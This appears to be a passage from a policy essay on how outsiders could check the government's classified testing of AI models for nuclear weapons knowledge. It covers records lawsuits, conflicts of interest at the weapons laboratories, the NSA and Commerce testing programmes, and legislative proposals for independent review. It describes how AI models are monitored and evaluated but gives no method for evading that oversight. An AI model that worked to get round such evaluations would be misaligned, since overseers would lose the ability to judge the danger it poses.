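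JASON has studied AI before, in a 2017 report for the Pentagon, but that was years before the current chatbots. A government sponsor normally commissions each JASON study, decides what to ask and controls what the public sees, so an agency that doesn't want a review can choose not to order one. Congress can prevent this by requiring a study by law. A panel would also need people who understand language models, since a physicist who rarely uses one may not notice that the testers could have got much more out of the model.

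### Records requests and reporters

Anyone can ask a federal agency for records under the Freedom of Information Act, and can sue if the agency refuses. The Act exempts classified information, information that another statute protects, companies' confidential business information and internal deliberations. All four exemptions could apply to a request for the results of testing a model's nuclear weapons knowledge. A request for the number of tests, their dates or the text of NNSA's agreement with Anthropic would be more likely to succeed.

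A lawsuit over the June order shows that a requester may get little information. The order asks developers to let the government examine models with strong hacking ability for up to 30 days before the developers give them to selected "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework for these reviews by 1 August 2026 but did not publish it. These are cyber tests, and neither DOE nor NNSA is a party to the case.

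Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked the government for the framework, the names of the companies taking part and the legal basis for the reviews. Less than a month later, on 1 September, it sued two White House offices, the Commerce Department and the Treasury, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The government quickly handed over 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), a post by an AI researcher who often criticises the industry, describes the disclosure as very partial.

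The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the government said it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none. It cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, commercial confidentiality and the privacy of presidential and legal advice. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes this as a refusal despite the September agreement.

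The government did, however, supply an index of the records it was withholding, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises. It lists the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July, along with a draft of the executive order from May and 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The framework sets the rules for reviewing the country's models most capable at hacking, but outsiders don't know what those rules require or which models they cover. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons for withholding the records in the documents it reviewed.

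A similar lawsuit against DOE might at least produce a list of test reports with dates and lengths. The dates would show whether testing continued after the government's break with Anthropic in February 2026. An agency can sometimes refuse to confirm that records exist, but NNSA would find this harder to justify for a programme one of its officials has discussed in the press. Details of the tests could take decades to come out. Livermore finished its Nth Country Experiment in 1967, and government reviewers still withhold the bibliography.

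There is a legal route for requesting the benchmark's criteria and results, and Protect Democracy is using it. Hickok writes that the June order leaves no way to obtain them through information requests, which has been nearly true in practice so far.

Reporters face the same secrecy with fewer legal tools, though they can talk to people. The public first learned of NNSA's testing from Axios. Reporters can learn how the testing is organised and staffed more easily than whether it is technically sound. A former employee can often describe organisation and staffing without revealing a weapons secret, but a source who explained what was wrong with a classified question could go to prison. Officials also tend to volunteer the general aim and withhold the details. In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director discussed the agency's part in the new cyber tests but did not say which companies were participating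 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

### Testers who are also customers

The weapons laboratories have become customers of the companies whose models they help to test. In July 2025 Anthropic announced that Livermore was opening Claude to its whole staff of about 10,000 after a pilot programme. The company said that Claude would benefit research in fields including nuclear deterrence, and could help to analyse data including nuclear simulations. Livermore's chief technology officer praised the partnership in the same announcement. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's models on its Venado supercomputer.

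NNSA has staked some of its reputation on AI. In June 2026 it announced Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle it developed with AI and 3D printing, and NNSA (2026) presented the project as proof that the agency could go from design to flight faster and more cheaply. This gives NNSA officials who have promised savings from AI some reason to hope that the tests of AI models go well.

None of this shows that anyone has changed a grade. A conflict of interest is more likely to affect small decisions, such as how long to keep trying after a model refuses or whether an ambiguous answer deserves a warning. A developer's restrictions or a government ban would also inconvenience a laboratory that uses the model every day. A result that should alarm one part of a laboratory might even please another, because a model that reasons well about weapons is dangerous if the public can use it but useful to a warhead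 designer.

Voluntary testing adds to the problem, because a tester who depends on a company's goodwill may hesitate to embarrass it.

Developers benefit too, because they can cite government testing that no customer or journalist can inspect. Anthropic's system cards have described the NNSA partnership without giving a result. That description would be just as accurate if the tests had found serious danger, though readers may find it reassuring. The "no comment" policy would also make it hard for NNSA to correct a misleading impression. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic has misrepresented the results, but outsiders would probably not find out if a company did.

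Much of this criticism has a good answer. A developer lacks the classified information it would need to test its own models, and almost everyone who has that information works or has worked for the government. The laboratories also have a direct interest in finding danger, because NNSA handles nuclear emergencies and would have to deal with the consequences of a careless test. Wendin Smith, who spoke for the tests in 2024, was responsible for counterterrorism, not for modernising American warheads.

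That is a strong argument for letting NNSA run the tests, but it does not make outside review unnecessary. An interest in finding danger can also distort results, because an agency that reports a growing threat has a better case for more money. NNSA has already cited AI risks in requesting new computer systems. Favourable findings about Claude once suited some officials, but the administration has been in a dispute with Anthropic since February 2026, so unfavourable ones could now suit others.

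NNSA could help outsiders judge these conflicts without helping anyone build a weapon. It could disclose whether the testers use the same models in their other work, whether anyone who buys AI for a laboratory can see or influence a result, and who decides when graders disagree.

### The NSA's benchmark and the Commerce centre

The cyber tests under the June order are the closest public comparison to NNSA's nuclear tests. Both use classified standards and depend on companies volunteering, and in both an expert agency keeps the detailed results. The cyber programme has attracted far more criticism, perhaps because many more people outside government understand hacking.

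In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that the NSA's director helps to set the classified standard and also makes the final decision on whether a model meets it. Liu argues that if the standard is badly designed, nobody outside that process with the relevant expertise can catch the error. IAPS, a research institute on AI policy, was more favourable to the order. It welcomed the effort to build institutions for AI emergencies before they happen, but noted that important questions about implementation remained open.

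Liu's objection is stronger for the nuclear tests. DOE decides what counts as a nuclear secret, and an agency within it runs the tests and decides what the developer may learn. DOE's classification officials could also decide how much of an outside critic's report the public may read.

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from the federally funded research and development centres, which are privately run organisations that work for government agencies under long-term contracts. Her examples include centres run by MITRE, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University. The centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and the rules on their outside work keep them from depending on AI companies for money. The agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors examine a cloud service before the government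 uses it.

Copying this for nuclear tests would be difficult because Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia are already federally funded centres, so NNSA's arrangement has the feature that is supposed to provide independence. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* describes such centres as both independent and aligned with the priorities of their sponsoring agency. These qualities conflict when the agency's priority is to avoid an embarrassing result. A nuclear version of Liu's plan would need a centre whose main sponsor is not DOE, and that centre would have to get access to Restricted Data and borrow or hire weapons experts. Retired designers could do some of this work, but many would be reviewing former colleagues.

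Formal independence may also give little protection from political pressure, as recent events at the Commerce centre suggest. According to the November 2026 Associated Press story on the centre, carried by ABC News, officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. The story relied on two anonymous former officials, so the details are hard to confirm. Critics feared the White House might alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

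The centre had already stopped publishing reports on models. A director hired in April had lost the job within days, the next had resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute had then filled in. None of this concerns nuclear testing, but if the White House can quietly change whom a civilian testing centre answers to, it could do the same to a classified programme, and outsiders would be less likely to hear about it. NNSA is semi-autonomous by law, which protects it from some interference by the rest of DOE, but the president still appoints its administrator.

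### What the proposals would let outsiders verify

Many of the 2026 proposals aim to make companies safer. They differ much more in what they would let people outside government verify, particularly about nuclear weapons.

| Proposal | What outsiders could verify | What they would still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Federally funded centres as assessors | That a second organisation had reviewed the tests | Its reasons, and the tests themselves |
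| DOE evaluation programme | Which models DOE had tested, if it published a list | The quality of the tests |
| Mandatory standards and continuous independent testing | Whether a company met the published standards | Any standard that stayed classified |
| Published hazard levels with examiners inside companies | What safeguards each level requires | How a model received its nuclear level |

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want an evaluation programme for advanced AI inside DOE. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September 2026 they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. A programme written into law would be harder for a president to cancel than Biden's memorandum was. If Congress made participation compulsory, a company could no longer withdraw its models over a contract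 dispute.

Neither improvement would make DOE's results easier to check. A statute could even make matters worse by giving DOE, which already holds all the results, more authority over companies without increasing anyone's authority over DOE itself. The bill's value to outsiders would depend on provisions such as a yearly unclassified report, a right of access for GAO, and a requirement that DOE list the models it has tested.

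In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, outlined a broader plan that calls for mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). In most fields, an independent tester can be a university or a non-profit group, but in nuclear testing it can be independent only of the developer, because any qualified tester needs the government's permission to see the answers. A law that didn't define "independent" might change nothing, because NNSA's existing tests could already qualify.

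The most ambitious plan is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November. DOE's laboratories would work with the Commerce Department's standards institute and with defence, intelligence and health agencies to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the government would publish them within six months. Teams of federal examiners would work inside the leading AI companies, as bank examiners do in large banks, and would have full access to models and facilities.

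Publishing the levels would help because customers could then compare the safeguards required for a model at a given level with those the company had announced. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic currently publishes a nuclear threshold clear enough for this comparison.

The proposal models its levels partly on DOE's hazard categories for nuclear facilities, but those categories are easier to check. DOE sorts facilities largely by comparing the amount of radioactive material they hold with published thresholds, so two inspectors with the same inventory should reach the same category. A model's nuclear level would depend on secret questions and the judgement of a few graders, so publishing the scale would not let anyone repeat the measurement.

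Publishing each model's level would carry the same risk as publishing its test score. Even if the government kept the nuclear rating secret and published only the required safeguards, outsiders might guess the rating from unusually strict safeguards. The government could get around this by giving each model a single level based on its worst hazard. If a model was rated highly for biology, its level would then reveal little about its nuclear knowledge.

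If resident examiners had clearances, they could read NNSA's findings and see whether the company acted on them, which nobody outside the two organisations can do now. They could also check how many conversations the nuclear classifier flags and what happens to them. But they would examine companies, and the proposal provides nobody to examine the laboratories that help to set the levels.

Congress could fill that gap without creating a new institution. It could require NNSA to publish basic facts about its tests each year, ask GAO to confirm them, and order a JASON study of the questions and grades every few years. JASON would supply the weapons expertise that GAO's auditors lack, but it does not have GAO's legal authority. These requirements would fit naturally in the annual defence bill, which already sets policy for NNSA.
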